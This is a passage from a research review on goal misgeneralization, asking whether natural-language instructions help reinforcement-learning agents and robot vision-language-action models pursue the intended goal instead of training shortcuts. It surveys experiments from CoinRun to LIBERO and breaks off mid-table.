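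Later work on feature selection used stronger models. *LLM-Select* (2024) asked GPT-4 to score each feature's importance between 0 and 1, one feature at a time and without examples, and found that this often selected good features. *LLM4FS* (2025) found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as data-driven methods, though somewhat worse in places. A hybrid in which the language model applied statistical methods to about 200 rows of data did better than the language model alone. These results suggest that the language model's prior is useful when data are scarce, but they don't separate the effect of the feature names' meaning from the effect of other information in the prompt.

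Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, tested the effect of feature names directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the same summary statistics with the true feature names, with anonymous labels, or with the true names shuffled among the columns. They hid the dataset and target names and had the model select the same number of features in each condition. On three regression datasets, the mean R² (the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain) was 0.556 with true names, against 0.359 with anonymous labels. On three classification datasets, the names made little difference.

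Wrong column names could do far more harm than missing ones. On a dataset of house prices, anonymous labels lowered R² by only 0.03, but shuffled names lowered it from 0.886 to 0.542. The model tended to pick the same names whichever columns they were attached to, so it selected entirely different columns with true and shuffled names. Statistical methods using a similar number of features did better overall than a version of Qwen that Memar and colleagues had trained for the task. Larger models may more easily detect that a name doesn't fit its column's statistics, but the shuffling test included no larger models.

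### Pretrained encoders and new wording

Outside knowledge can also reach an agent through the part of its network that reads the instruction. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) used BERT, a text model that turns each word or part of a word into a vector based on the whole sentence. They trained agents in a simulated 3D room with template instructions such as "Put a mug on the tray". They kept BERT's weights frozen because they expected that adjusting them during the long training would make them fit the templates too closely. They used reinforcement learning to train the rest of the network to act on BERT's vectors and the camera images.

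The test instructions either used synonyms or were typed freely by people, typos included. For the task of putting objects on a bed or a tray, the templates contained 19 different words and the human instructions contained 180. The main results for that task were as follows.

| How the agent encoded the instruction | Template | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Human wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random vectors | 99% | 15% | 39% |
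| Encoder trained from scratch, with artificial typos | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, word vectors averaged | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an added layer linking words to images | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| The same, with artificial typos | 98% | 70% | 70% |

An agent that put a random object in a random place would succeed 17% of the time. New human players succeeded 69% of the time on the human instructions, though this estimate comes from only five people playing twenty episodes each.

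The synonym results are good evidence that pretraining supplies knowledge the training data lack. An encoder trained from scratch had no way to learn that a "cup" is like a "mug", and it scored below chance when both nouns changed. Context mattered too, since an agent with pretrained word vectors that don't change with the sentence reached only 36% on the same test.

Pretraining explains less of the success with human wording. A BERT agent trained without artificial typos did worse on human wording than an agent whose encoder was trained from scratch with them, and adding typos to the training raised the best BERT agent's accuracy from 43% to 70%. The typos made the training more varied, and they contributed at least as much as BERT's pretrained knowledge.

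These results concern rephrasing, because the agent had already learned to put each object in each place. Hill and colleagues didn't confound the objects with a shortcut, and a frozen encoder would probably not have helped if they had. The encoder adds knowledge of which words are alike, but the policy still learns how to respond to them from its own episodes. If the mug was always in the corner during training, and the policy learned to respond to "mug" by going there, BERT would place "cup" near "mug" and the policy would go to the corner for a cup as well.

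### Choosing what the policy can see

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used the language model earlier, to control the policy's visual input. Their simulation had a robot arm and 29 kinds of object in 81 colours and textures. They gave GPT-4 the instruction and asked, for each kind and each colour, whether the target could have that property. An image editor then turned the camera image into a mask, with ones where relevant objects were and zeros everywhere else. The policy learned from demonstrations to map the mask to a movement. The instruction affected the policy's behaviour only through the mask.

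This arrangement allowed a test with a new instruction. In training, each scene contained one object, such as a tomato or an apple, with an instruction that named it. At test, both objects were present, and the instructions included the new one, "Bring me a fruit". The policies with masks handled the familiar and new instructions better than an ordinary imitation policy that received the sentence as a vector from a pretrained encoder. GPT-4 could translate the new word "fruit" into objects that the policy knew how to pick up. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing an unseen goal, although it used only 20 test scenes per task and the movements were familiar.

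Peng and colleagues also tested policies on changed scenes. For example, they trained policies on red and blue objects, then tested them on pink ones or added a distracting object. Policies with masks were again more robust, since the mask removes the distractor and is unaffected by the change of colour. Policies did about as well when people listed the relevant features by hand, so much of this benefit comes from the filtering itself, and GPT-4 mainly saved time. In some experiments the list also determined which objects and colours appeared in the demonstrations, so a good list improved both the training data and the mask.

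A mask of this kind can remove a shortcut based on appearance, such as the colour of the background, but not one based on position. If an image editor removed everything from CoinRun except the character and the coin, "move right" would still fit every training level. Peng and colleagues did not have this problem because they placed their targets at random among four positions, but they acknowledge that relative position is hard to capture in their lists of features.

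### Judging behaviour where the agent is likely to fail

A language model can also predict where training will go wrong. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this in a version of the mouse-and-cheese maze. In training, the cheese lay within a region in the upper right corner, and they varied the size of that region from 1 to 10. At test, the cheese could be anywhere. Two thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of the maze and examples of the mouse's paths, and asked how the setup might lead to the wrong goal. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. By asking this question, they had already suggested that there was a problem. GPT-4 may also have partly recalled the answer, because Langosco and colleagues had already published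 an experiment with this maze.

Following the suggestion, Nait El Barj and Sautory generated mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 of the mouse's paths through them. GPT-4 compared the paths in 1,800 pairs, and a reward model R learned to reproduce its preferences. The reward model predicts that GPT-4 prefers path ω₁ to path ω₂ with probability

P(ω₁ ≻ ω₂) = exp ΣR(ω₁) / [exp ΣR(ω₁) + exp ΣR(ω₂)],

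where ΣR(ω) is the total reward along a path. If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. The mouse then finished its training in the original mazes with R in place of the ordinary reward. (Rewards computed directly from images by vision-language models are a related approach.)

The method raised the test reward for regions of size 2 to 7 and 9, most at size 4. GPT-4 didn't need to be good at mazes for this to work. It judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, where guessing would give 50%, but solved only 10% of the mazes. The method didn't help at size 1 because the cheese was always in the corner, so even a perfect reward model would have rewarded seeking the corner as much as seeking the cheese.

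The improvement at the other sizes may also come more from the new mazes than from the language model. The reward model learned from paths in which the cheese and the corner were apart. A program that generates such mazes places the cheese itself, so it could have labelled the same 158 paths without error. Nait El Barj and Sautory had a reasonable motivation for their method, which they designed for cases where the true reward is unavailable outside the original training environment. But to measure what GPT-4 contributed, they would have needed a reward model trained on the program's labels for comparison.

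### Unusual tasks and missing descriptions

A prior helps only to the extent that the task resembles what people usually write about. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, which Choi and colleagues themselves cite, all prediction methods do equally well when averaged over every way the data could have arisen. A method that does better on ordinary tasks must therefore do worse on others. If the island robot were a pond cleaner, a prior from text about ordinary robots would keep it away from its work, unless the designer mentioned the pond. None of the agent experiments above includes a task that defies common sense. The shuffled names of Memar and colleagues come closest, and there the language model followed the names.

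A language model's common sense can also be wrong in small ways that are hard to spot. In a user study, Peng and colleagues showed participants the lists that GPT-4 had produced. For "a vowel that has multiple colors", the list of textures wrongly included plain yellow and plain dark green, and it included "yellow swirl" but left out "red swirl". A policy trained with this list would learn to recognise some of the right objects and not others, and no error message would appear.

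All these methods need someone or something to put the situation into words. Choi and colleagues say their method can't be used without descriptions of the variables. In Peng and colleagues' simulated experiments, the simulator supplied a correct name for every object. They also tried the method on a real four-legged robot, which had to fetch fruit and throw away drinks after a single demonstration of each task. It usually succeeded, and most of its failures occurred when the vision system found an object but couldn't describe it well enough for the language model to recognise it as relevant.

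## The view that varied training does the work, not language

Some of the gains in the experiments above came with artificial typos or new mazes in the training, so they may be due more to varied training than to language. Sceptics argue more generally that an agent generalises when its training varies enough to make the intended rule the easiest one to learn. They think language appears to help because it tends to come with more tasks or more labels.

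With n colours and n shapes, an agent that learns every pairing as a separate fact has n² facts to learn, while an agent that learns colours and shapes separately has 2n. If n is 2, both have four facts to learn, so training gives no reason to prefer the second solution. If n is 10, the first has 100 and the second has 20. Only the second agent can handle a pairing it has never met. Neural networks don't count facts, but the comparison suggests why new kinds of experience might help where more of the same would not.

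Varied training can also weaken a shortcut without language, as it did in CoinRun when a few training levels had a randomly placed coin.

### The same language with different training

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the 2019 study in which Hill and colleagues held out pairings of colour and shape. All the main experiments used template instructions, and the agents learned the words from scratch, so differences in the results must come from something other than the language. In the best results, agents in a simulated 3D room learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them, then lifted the others on request with near-perfect accuracy. In a similar test, agents that had only lifted certain objects during training could place them on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy.

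The agents had much more trouble with negation. The room held two objects, and an instruction such as "find a not box" meant going to the one that wasn't a box. In training, the agents learned to find all the objects but received negated instructions for only some of them.

| Words negated in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
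| 100 | 91% | 78% |

An agent trained with six object words and told to avoid a new object was more likely to go to that object than to the correct one. It was competent but had the wrong goal. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned "not box" as a name for the training objects other than the box. With 100 words, learning what "not" means is presumably easier than memorising 100 such names. But each extra word came with an extra object, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents benefited from more varied language or more varied scenes.

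Viewpoint affected generalisation even when the instructions stayed the same. Hill and colleagues built the putting task both in the 3D room and in a flat grid. Agents practised putting three objects on the bed, then had to do the same with seven others that they had only lifted. Agents succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room and 40% in the grid when they saw all of it from above. Grid agents given a smaller view centred on themselves succeeded 60% of the time. Hiding part of the grid didn't produce this benefit by itself. The centred view probably helped because an agent at a fixed place in its own image sees a nearby object the same way wherever it stands. These averages come from only five agents per condition, and results varied a lot among the grid agents.

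Hill and colleagues also compared a moving agent with a classifier that saw one still image and answered "left" or "right". On unseen pairings of colour and shape, the agent scored 100% and the classifier 80%. An agent that approaches an object sees it from many distances and angles, which works like extra training data. But the classifier also learned by a different method and had to judge objects from further away, so the variety of views may not account for the whole difference.

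In the comparison described earlier, the small gap between agents with and without language almost disappeared with more training. Both did far better than chance on unseen combinations. This shows that language is not necessary for this kind of generalisation, at least in a simple grid where the reward itself depends on colour and shape.

### Overfitting to the text

Language can even make an agent worse at handling new combinations. Neural networks often fail to interpret unfamiliar phrases built from familiar parts, so *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a grid-world test of such phrases. *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues) examined a related failure using BabyAI++, an extension of BabyAI with coloured floor tiles. The effect of each colour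 changes between episodes, and the agent receives a text that describes the situation rather than the goal, such as "green tiles are trap". A trap ends the episode without a reward, while a slippery tile increases the reward.

In the training version of the level PickupLoc, blue tiles could be traps and green tiles could be slippery, or tiles of either colour could instead swap the agent's left and right turns. The test added slippery blue tiles and green traps. So an agent could learn in training that green tiles are never fatal, regardless of their description in the text.

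Cao and colleagues compared an agent that received no text with three ways of combining text and image. The simplest joins the two sets of features. FiLM, a common method, rescales and shifts each visual feature F_c to give γ_cF_c + β_c, where the network computes γ_c and β_c from the text. Their own method uses attention to estimate which sentence applies to each grid square and attaches that sentence's features there. The table gives success rates for PickupLoc with reinforcement learning and for a larger level, GoToRedBall-v2, with imitation learning.

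| Agent | PickupLoc, training | PickupLoc, test | GoToRedBall-v2, training | GoToRedBall-v2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 92.1% | 86.3% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Joined features | 92.0% | 88.0% | 68.8% | 54.8% |
| FiLM | 94.4% | 70.1% | 91.4% | 53.7% |
| Attention | 94.9% | 91.9% | 87.1% | 62.8% |

The FiLM agent learned PickupLoc well but did worse at test than the agent that couldn't read. Attention recovered nearly all of that loss, presumably because an agent that links the word "trap" to a square can avoid that square whatever its colour. The attention agent still lost 24 percentage points on GoToRedBall-v2. The test levels also included combinations from training, so the drop on new combinations alone was probably larger.

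The agents with text had the same descriptions and the same kind of training, so the differences between them come from the structure of the network, not from language or variety. Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023), in *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, found an even larger effect of network structure with instructions written by people. Their agent had to carry out tasks such as "slice lettuce with knife" in a simulated kitchen. In training it had sliced other foods but had only ever picked lettuce up.

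The agent chose actions by estimating their value, meaning the total reward it could expect afterwards. One version gave a separate value to every pair of an interaction b and an object o. The other added two scores,

Q(b, o) = f_action(b) + f_object(o),

where both scores also depend on the instruction and the first depends on what the agent sees. The version with separate values has no experience of slicing lettuce to draw on. The additive version can combine a high score for slicing with a high score for lettuce. On new wordings of familiar tasks, the two versions succeeded 85% and 87% of the time. When a familiar kind of task involved a new pair of objects, their success rates were 44% and 94%. When the task itself was new for the object, as with slicing lettuce, they were 34% and 91%.

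A network that treated each combination of action and object as a separate case could therefore make only limited use of a sentence's reusable parts. The additive agent also had help from the experiment's design, in which Logeswaran and colleagues used a single kitchen, gave the agent the correct identity of every nearby object, and chose training tasks in which each object appeared several times.

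### Translating sentences into a compact code

Natural language also varies in ways that have nothing to do with the goal. In *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation*, Pang, Yang and colleagues tried to remove this variation before it reached the policy. Their 2023 system, TALAR, turns each instruction into a short string of ones and zeros, which they call a task language, and gives the policy that string instead of the sentence.

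Training begins with pairs of states, before and after a task, each labelled with an instruction. One network turns each pair into a code. Some digits pick out objects, and others record whether a relation holds between them. For example, in 1 100 010, the first 1 could mean that the relation holds, while 100 and 010 pick out the first and second of three objects. Another network predicts words of the instruction from this code, which pushes the first network to encode whatever the instruction was about. A translator built on BERT then learns to produce the code from the instruction alone, and the policy learns from the translated codes by reinforcement learning.

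Pang and colleagues tested TALAR in a simulated kitchen with six goals, each phrased in fifty ways by ChatGPT, and in a ball-pushing environment with eighty goals, each phrased in eighteen ways. They report success rates 63.2% and 13.4% higher than the baselines', with good performance on phrasings withheld from training. The baselines included policies given BERT's encoding of the sentence and policies given one-hot codes. TALAR gave nearly identical codes to different phrasings of the same goal, while BERT's encodings were more spread out. So TALAR kept I(N; W), the information about the goal, and discarded much of H(W | N), the style.

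The test used only new phrasings of goals that had appeared in training. TALAR also learned from 50,000 labelled pairs of states in the kitchen and 100,000 in the other environment, which the plain BERT baselines did not use. The extra data can't be the whole explanation, because TALAR also did better than two other baselines that trained on the same recordings by copying the actions. TALAR learned its codes by predicting the words of instructions, so while the results are a reason not to feed raw sentences to a policy, they also show that language works well as a source of supervision.

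### Replacing the sentence with another code

To find out what a sentence contributes, experimenters can give the agent the same goal in another form. Each form tests a different explanation.

| Goal code | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary identifier | Which goal it is | Any similarity between goals |
| One vector for the whole sentence | All the information in the sentence | The separate words |
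| Unordered words | The words | Their order |
| List of facts | The facts, as separate parts | Wording, and any knowledge attached to it |
| Goal image | The appearance of the finished scene | The distinction between what matters and what is incidental |

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of the first three controls with agents that pushed coloured objects. As noted earlier, the agents given identifiers fell behind when there were many instructions. For the second control, the experimenters trained a network to compress each sentence into a vector from which it could reconstruct the sentence without error. Agents given these vectors therefore had the same information as agents given sentences.

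With sentences, agents completed an average of 21.5 instructions per episode on both the training instructions and a random sample of unseen ones. With the compressed code, they completed 6.3 on the training instructions and 5.8 on the unseen ones. In a harder test, "red" appeared only in the second half of training instructions but in the first half of every test instruction. Agents with sentences fell from 20.1 instructions per episode in training to 8.1 in the test, and those with the compressed code fell from 7.5 to 0.8. Agents acting at random completed 0.2.

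These results rule out extra information as the explanation. However, the agents with the compressed code barely learned the training task, which partly explains their low test scores. A fairer comparison is the share of training performance that agents kept on the harder test, which was about 40% with sentences and 10% with the code.

The control closest to shuffled sentences gave agents the words without their order. These agents learned faster at first but levelled off at about 8 instructions per episode, well below the agents given sentences. Word order matters in this environment because an instruction can describe where one object should be in relation to another. None of the three controls has separate entries for colour, shape and relation, so the experiment shows that ordered, reusable parts help, but not that the parts have to be words.

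Hamm (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen, includes a control of this kind. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, move a block, or do two such tasks in sequence. The policy first learned to reach goals shown as images. These were encoded by CLIP, a model pretrained to place matching images and sentences close together. Hamm then froze the part of the policy that processes the current state and action, and trained the rest on goals given in other forms. Two of these, a sentence and a list of facts, described exactly the same conditions, while a third gave only the approximate positions of objects.

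| Task | CLIP image | CLIP sentence | List of facts | Object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 100% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Pick and place | 45% | 38% | 8% | 20% |
| Pick and place + drawer | 35% | 35% | 0% | 15% |
| Push + drawer | 95% | 43% | 15% | 10% |
| Drawer + push | 90% | 68% | 72% | 50% |

Sentences beat lists of facts by about 30 percentage points on three of the five tasks, but not on the two that begin with the drawer. The gap was much smaller when Hamm tested single steps. The two versions of the policy scored 81% and 82% with sentences, and 76% and 72% with lists.

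The sentence's lead on the harder tasks may come from CLIP rather than from the structure of language. The frozen part of the policy had learned from CLIP images, and CLIP had already learned which sentences go with which images. Even before any training on text, the two policies succeeded 25% and 34% of the time when Hamm swapped the goal image for a sentence. The list of facts had no comparable pretraining. This fits the view that language brings in outside knowledge at least as well as the view that sentences are a better way to encode goals. The evidence also comes from only one simulated setting with few trials per task, and Hamm chose the training checkpoints by their success on these same tasks.

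Agents often did better with goal images than with sentences. A separate policy trained on unprocessed images succeeded on about 76% of trials overall, compared with about 58% for the best setting with sentences. But someone has to supply a picture of the finished scene, and the picture includes details that may not matter. For example, a photograph of the red ball in the top right corner fits both "go to the red ball" and "go to the top right corner". An instruction can leave such details out, so "put a red ball in front of a blue cube" fits many scenes that look quite different.

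### Cheap labels and names for new goals

Defenders of language can accept that varied training explains much of the generalisation and still argue that language makes variety easier to achieve. A varied training set needs a label for every task, and people can write sentences quickly. Logeswaran and colleagues collected five descriptions of each of 35 tasks from online workers. Programs can also label past episodes in words, which adds variety without new behaviour. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paraphrases and synonyms expanded 600 instructions to more than 10,000. Agents given sentences improved as the number of instructions grew, whereas agents given identifiers had to treat each new phrasing as a new goal.

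This supports the claim that sentences let an agent share experience between related labels, but it doesn't show that varying the wording can replace varying the situations. If the coin is beside the wall in every level, rewording "get the coin" won't change that. In BabyAI++, every combination of colour and effect had an obvious description, but the FiLM agent still failed on the combinations it hadn't experienced.

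The other part of the reply is that language can name new combinations using words the agent already knows. The test with "red" in a new position is the clearest support for this, although the compressed code performed weakly in training. A list of facts can also name new combinations, but only if a designer has chosen the facts in advance and can detect them. Hamm could read them directly from the simulator. People can describe a goal in words without such a list, which is a considerable advantage outside a simulation. Hamm's results suggest that a sentence adds little when the list exists and the goal is a single step.

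## Do agents obey the instruction when a shortcut works as well?

The most direct way to test whether words help is to train an agent with instructions that name the intended goal while a shortcut earns just as much reward. The agent is then tested where the goal and the shortcut require different actions. Under the earlier argument from Bayes' rule, a policy that learned its words only from such training should have no reason to prefer the named goal. Pretraining might change that, because a pretrained network's training data used the word "coin" in many other contexts.

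Starace's thesis addresses this question using BabyAI agents. Its code repository, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms, includes demonstration videos for "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb", but these don't measure how often an agent obeys the instruction when a shortcut is available.

### "Collect the coin" in CoinRun

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, tested this in CoinRun, where agents without instructions had run past the coin to the end of the level. They recorded 500 episodes of an expert player on levels with the coin at the far right, then trained a policy called InstructRL to imitate the recordings. InstructRL received the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin." with each image, and encoded both with a network pretrained on images and text. When the coin was elsewhere, InstructRL often failed to collect it.

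This isn't surprising, since every recording came with the same sentence. An input that never varies carries no information about which action to take, so the policy could not learn to use it from training. The pretrained encoder may well have represented "coin" correctly, but the policy could imitate the expert without using that representation.

Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy (ARP), the method that Kim and colleagues propose, turns the sentence into a number that changes as the agent moves. The number comes from CLIP, the model that places matching images and sentences close together. CLIP encodes the current image o_t and the instruction x as vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

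r_t = cos(f_image(o_t), f_text(x)).

ARP labels every recorded step with its return, the total reward from that step to the end of the recording (R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T). The policy learns to reproduce the expert's action from the recent images and the return, without ever receiving the instruction itself.

Future rewards are unknown at test time, so ARP starts with a target return higher than 90% of those in the recordings. After each step it subtracts the reward just received, R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t. If the target is 30 and the current image scores 0.25, the next target is 29.75. The score tends to rise as the agent approaches the coin, wherever the coin is, so the target falls faster when the agent is moving towards the coin than when it is moving past it. A policy sensitive to this difference has a clue to the coin's position that InstructRL's fixed sentence could not provide.

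A second version, called ARP+ here, first adapts CLIP to the game. It adds small layers and trains them on the same recordings to make the score change smoothly with progress towards the goal and to help predict which action led from one image to the next. This step improved the results, even though it could have taught CLIP the shortcut too, since the coin was always at the far right in those recordings.

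Both versions beat InstructRL in CoinRun and in two mazes. Kim and colleagues give each score as a percentage of the success rate of an expert trained on the same kind of level. With the coin in random places, ARP scored 63% and ARP+ scored 72%. In the first maze, the agent trained with cheese in the top right corner, and ARP+ scored 36% when the cheese moved, down from 75% in training. In the second maze, agents trained with the instruction "Navigate a maze to collect the line" and the yellow line that Langosco and colleagues had used as a target. They then had to choose a red line over a yellow gem. ARP+ scored 41%, down from 64% in training, so the method reduced the problem but did not solve it.

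ARP+ also helped a simulated robot arm lift a cup from a part of the table where no cup had stood in training. It succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy that received no text. ARP with the unadapted CLIP did about as well as the policy without text.

### The words or the running score?

ARP differs from InstructRL mainly by updating its goal signal at every step, so its advantage may have little to do with language. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the sentence with a picture of the goal. One policy received the picture as an extra input, much as InstructRL receives its sentence. A second policy used the similarity between the current image and the picture as its reward, as ARP does with the sentence. The second policy did better than the first in all three tests, and ARP did about as well as the second. A reward updated at every step therefore helps whether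 the goal is given as a picture or a sentence. A sentence is more convenient, because the picture has to come from the test environment.

The content of the sentence matters to some extent. Performance fell sharply when Kim and colleagues computed the reward from a sentence about a conference venue. But it also fell on the training levels, so the result mainly shows that ARP needs a score related to the task. A better control would have put two objects in the same level and changed which one the sentence named.

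Kim and colleagues also examined the effect of CLIP's pretraining by replacing CLIP with a smaller network that learned to match images and text from the game recordings alone.

| Environment | CLIP, training | CLIP, test | No pretraining, training | No pretraining, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90% | 72% | 77% | 62% |
| Maze with moved cheese | 75% | 36% | 19% | 33% |
| Maze with gem and line | 64% | 41% | 23% | 38% |

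In the mazes, pretraining made a large difference to the training scores but only a small difference to the test scores. The weaker agents could score higher at test than in training because the two percentages are relative to different experts. The smaller network learned about coins and cheese only from the confounded recordings, so outside knowledge of the words can't explain most of the test performance. It may explain some of the ten-point difference in CoinRun, although the smaller network was also weaker in other ways.

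A policy can ignore a running score, just as it can a sentence. ARP normally trains the policy to predict the return as well as the action. Without this extra objective, ARP and ARP+ both scored 56% in CoinRun, so ARP+'s better reward made no difference. With it, they reached the 63% and 72% reported above. A policy can evidently reach 56% while making little use of the signal, so the 72% is less impressive than it first appears.

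Kim and colleagues also tested new goals. They replaced the coin with a blue gem in a random place and changed the instruction to match. InstructRL scored 64%, ARP 77% and ARP+ 79%. With the coin gone, an agent could have succeeded by approaching anything that looked like a prize, or by running into the gem on its way right. In a harder maze, the agent was told to reach a red diagonal line, and the maze also contained a yellow gem and a red straight line. InstructRL scored 21%, ARP 33% and ARP+ 38%. ARP still did better than InstructRL, but an agent that reached one of the three objects at random would succeed a third of the time. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents used the words to choose the object.

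### Competing goals and the order of training

Agents' behaviour can be harder to describe than the simple choice between the coin and the end of the level that the CoinRun test suggests. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no apparent reason for the choice. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the goal, as if they were an unwritten instruction. If so, an agent may sometimes reach the named goal for reasons unrelated to the words, and an average success rate would not show this.

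Brown and Young found more order in the choices of their maze agents, which also received no instruction. Their scores model the probability that an agent chooses object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))),

so an advantage of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then on another, features of the first object stayed attractive even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive still, and the second object's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

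To predict these effects, Brown and Young simulate training with a much smaller model, a method they call latent policy gradients. A few numbers represent what the agent values and determine its modelled choices. In each stage of training, the simulation adjusts these numbers to increase

J = p + τh(p),

where p is the modelled probability of reaching that stage's goal and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. The constant τ allows for imperfect learning. With natural logarithms and τ = 0.5, for instance, J is highest at p = 0.88, so the adjustments stop there. Brown and Young report that the method predicts preferences accurately, including for kinds of training sequence it was not fitted to.

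This model suggests why a feature learned early can stop the agent from learning a later one. If the agent's existing preferences already bring p to 0.88, J cannot improve and the numbers don't change. The same may apply to words. When the scene alone is enough to produce the right behaviour, strengthening the connection between the instruction and the action does little to improve performance in training.

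### Changing the words but not the scene

Vision-language-action models ought to be more likely than the CoinRun agents to follow the instruction, since they start from models already trained on language and they train on many instructions. But robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a model can identify the task from the scene alone. Experimenters can test whether a model relies on the scene or the instruction by keeping the scene the same and giving an instruction for a different task.

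Plain success rates are hard to interpret in such a test because the robot may drop the right object. *MESA* (2026) therefore defines a language-following rate,

L = S / (S + D),

where S is the rate at which the robot completes the requested task and D the rate at which it completes another feasible task. If a robot completes the requested task in 20 trials and a different one in 60, L is 25%, however many trials end with nothing completed.

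Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, applied the changed-instruction test to four policies in six real scenes and in scenes from LIBERO, a popular collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Each new instruction named another object that the robot could see and reach, but kept the required movement and destination the same. The simulated training set contained all the objects. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, were vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

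| Setting and policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the old target | Language-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 14% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 1% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 2% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 7% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 4% |

The last column applies the formula from *MESA* to the completion rates reported by Jiang and colleagues, with the old task as the only alternative. The robots ignored the new target in at least four out of five trials, and usually completed the old task skilfully. With the new instruction as c₁ and the old task as c₂, this behaviour meets the earlier definition of goal misgeneralisation.

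In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with a wider range of new instructions. The target was sometimes an object that had only been part of the background, and sometimes one absent from the fine-tuning data. The first two columns below show success on the original LIBERO tasks. The last two show the share of trials with a new instruction in which the gripper touched each object, and it could touch both in the same trial.

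| Model | Original instruction | No instruction | Touched the newly named object | Touched the old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

Removing the instruction and changing it are different tests. The second column alone suggests that π0 depends heavily on language, yet when the instruction changed, it still touched the old target about twice as often as the new one. It apparently needed some instruction to function, but often didn't follow a different one. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already concluded in *LIBERO-Plus* that such models tend to ignore instructions completely. That is too strong for several models, although it comes close for OpenVLA-OFT.

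Lack of skill could explain some of the failures, since a robot may never have learned to pick up a background object. Fang and colleagues checked this by removing the old target from one set of scenes. Averaged over the three models, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the named object rose from 39% to 64%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. So the robots had been capable of many of the tasks they failed, but the old target had drawn them away from the named object.

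Information about the new target does reach the network. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, and could accurately recover the newly named target. The new words also changed the network's intermediate predictions of the action, but not enough to change which object the agent acted on. During fine-tuning, the internal representations had shifted from grouping by object towards grouping by scene. This is a problem for the view that language helps by bringing in outside knowledge. The models evidently retained the relevant knowledge, but fine-tuning had put little pressure on the policy to use it.

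Fang and colleagues tried to amplify whatever influence the words had. Their method computes one action with the instruction, a_l, and another without it, a_0, and then executes

a = a_0 + ω(a_l − a_0).

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 10 cm to the right without the instruction and 6 cm with it. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the gripper moves 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10) = 4 cm. In the better of two versions, the movement without the instruction (a_0) comes from a separately trained policy that takes no language input. This version raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 46.3%, and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%, but π0.5 still touched the old target in 52.2% of trials. A larger ω further reduces the scene's influence but eventually makes the movements inaccurate.

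### Training in which the words are necessary

If robots ignore instructions because they can infer the task from the scene, they should rely on instructions more when they can't. All the tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite use the same scene, and without an instruction, the three models of Fang and colleagues succeeded on only 3% to 10% of them. By contrast, *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions still succeeded on 44.6% of trials over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them.

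Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much an agent needs the instruction to identify its task in a given dataset. Their measure is H(T | S), the uncertainty about the task T that remains after seeing the initial scene S. A scene with one task contributes 0 bits, and a scene with 16 equally common tasks contributes 4. They calculate that four standard LIBERO suites average 0.88 bits, much of which presumably comes from LIBERO-Goal. They built a training set with 75 tasks in only six kinds of initial scene, which gives 3.78 bits.

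Guo and colleagues scored nine policies trained on this set for whether each attempted the right thing, separately from whether it succeeded. The scores for π0.5, averaged over four groups of tasks, were as follows.

| Test | With the instruction | With an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
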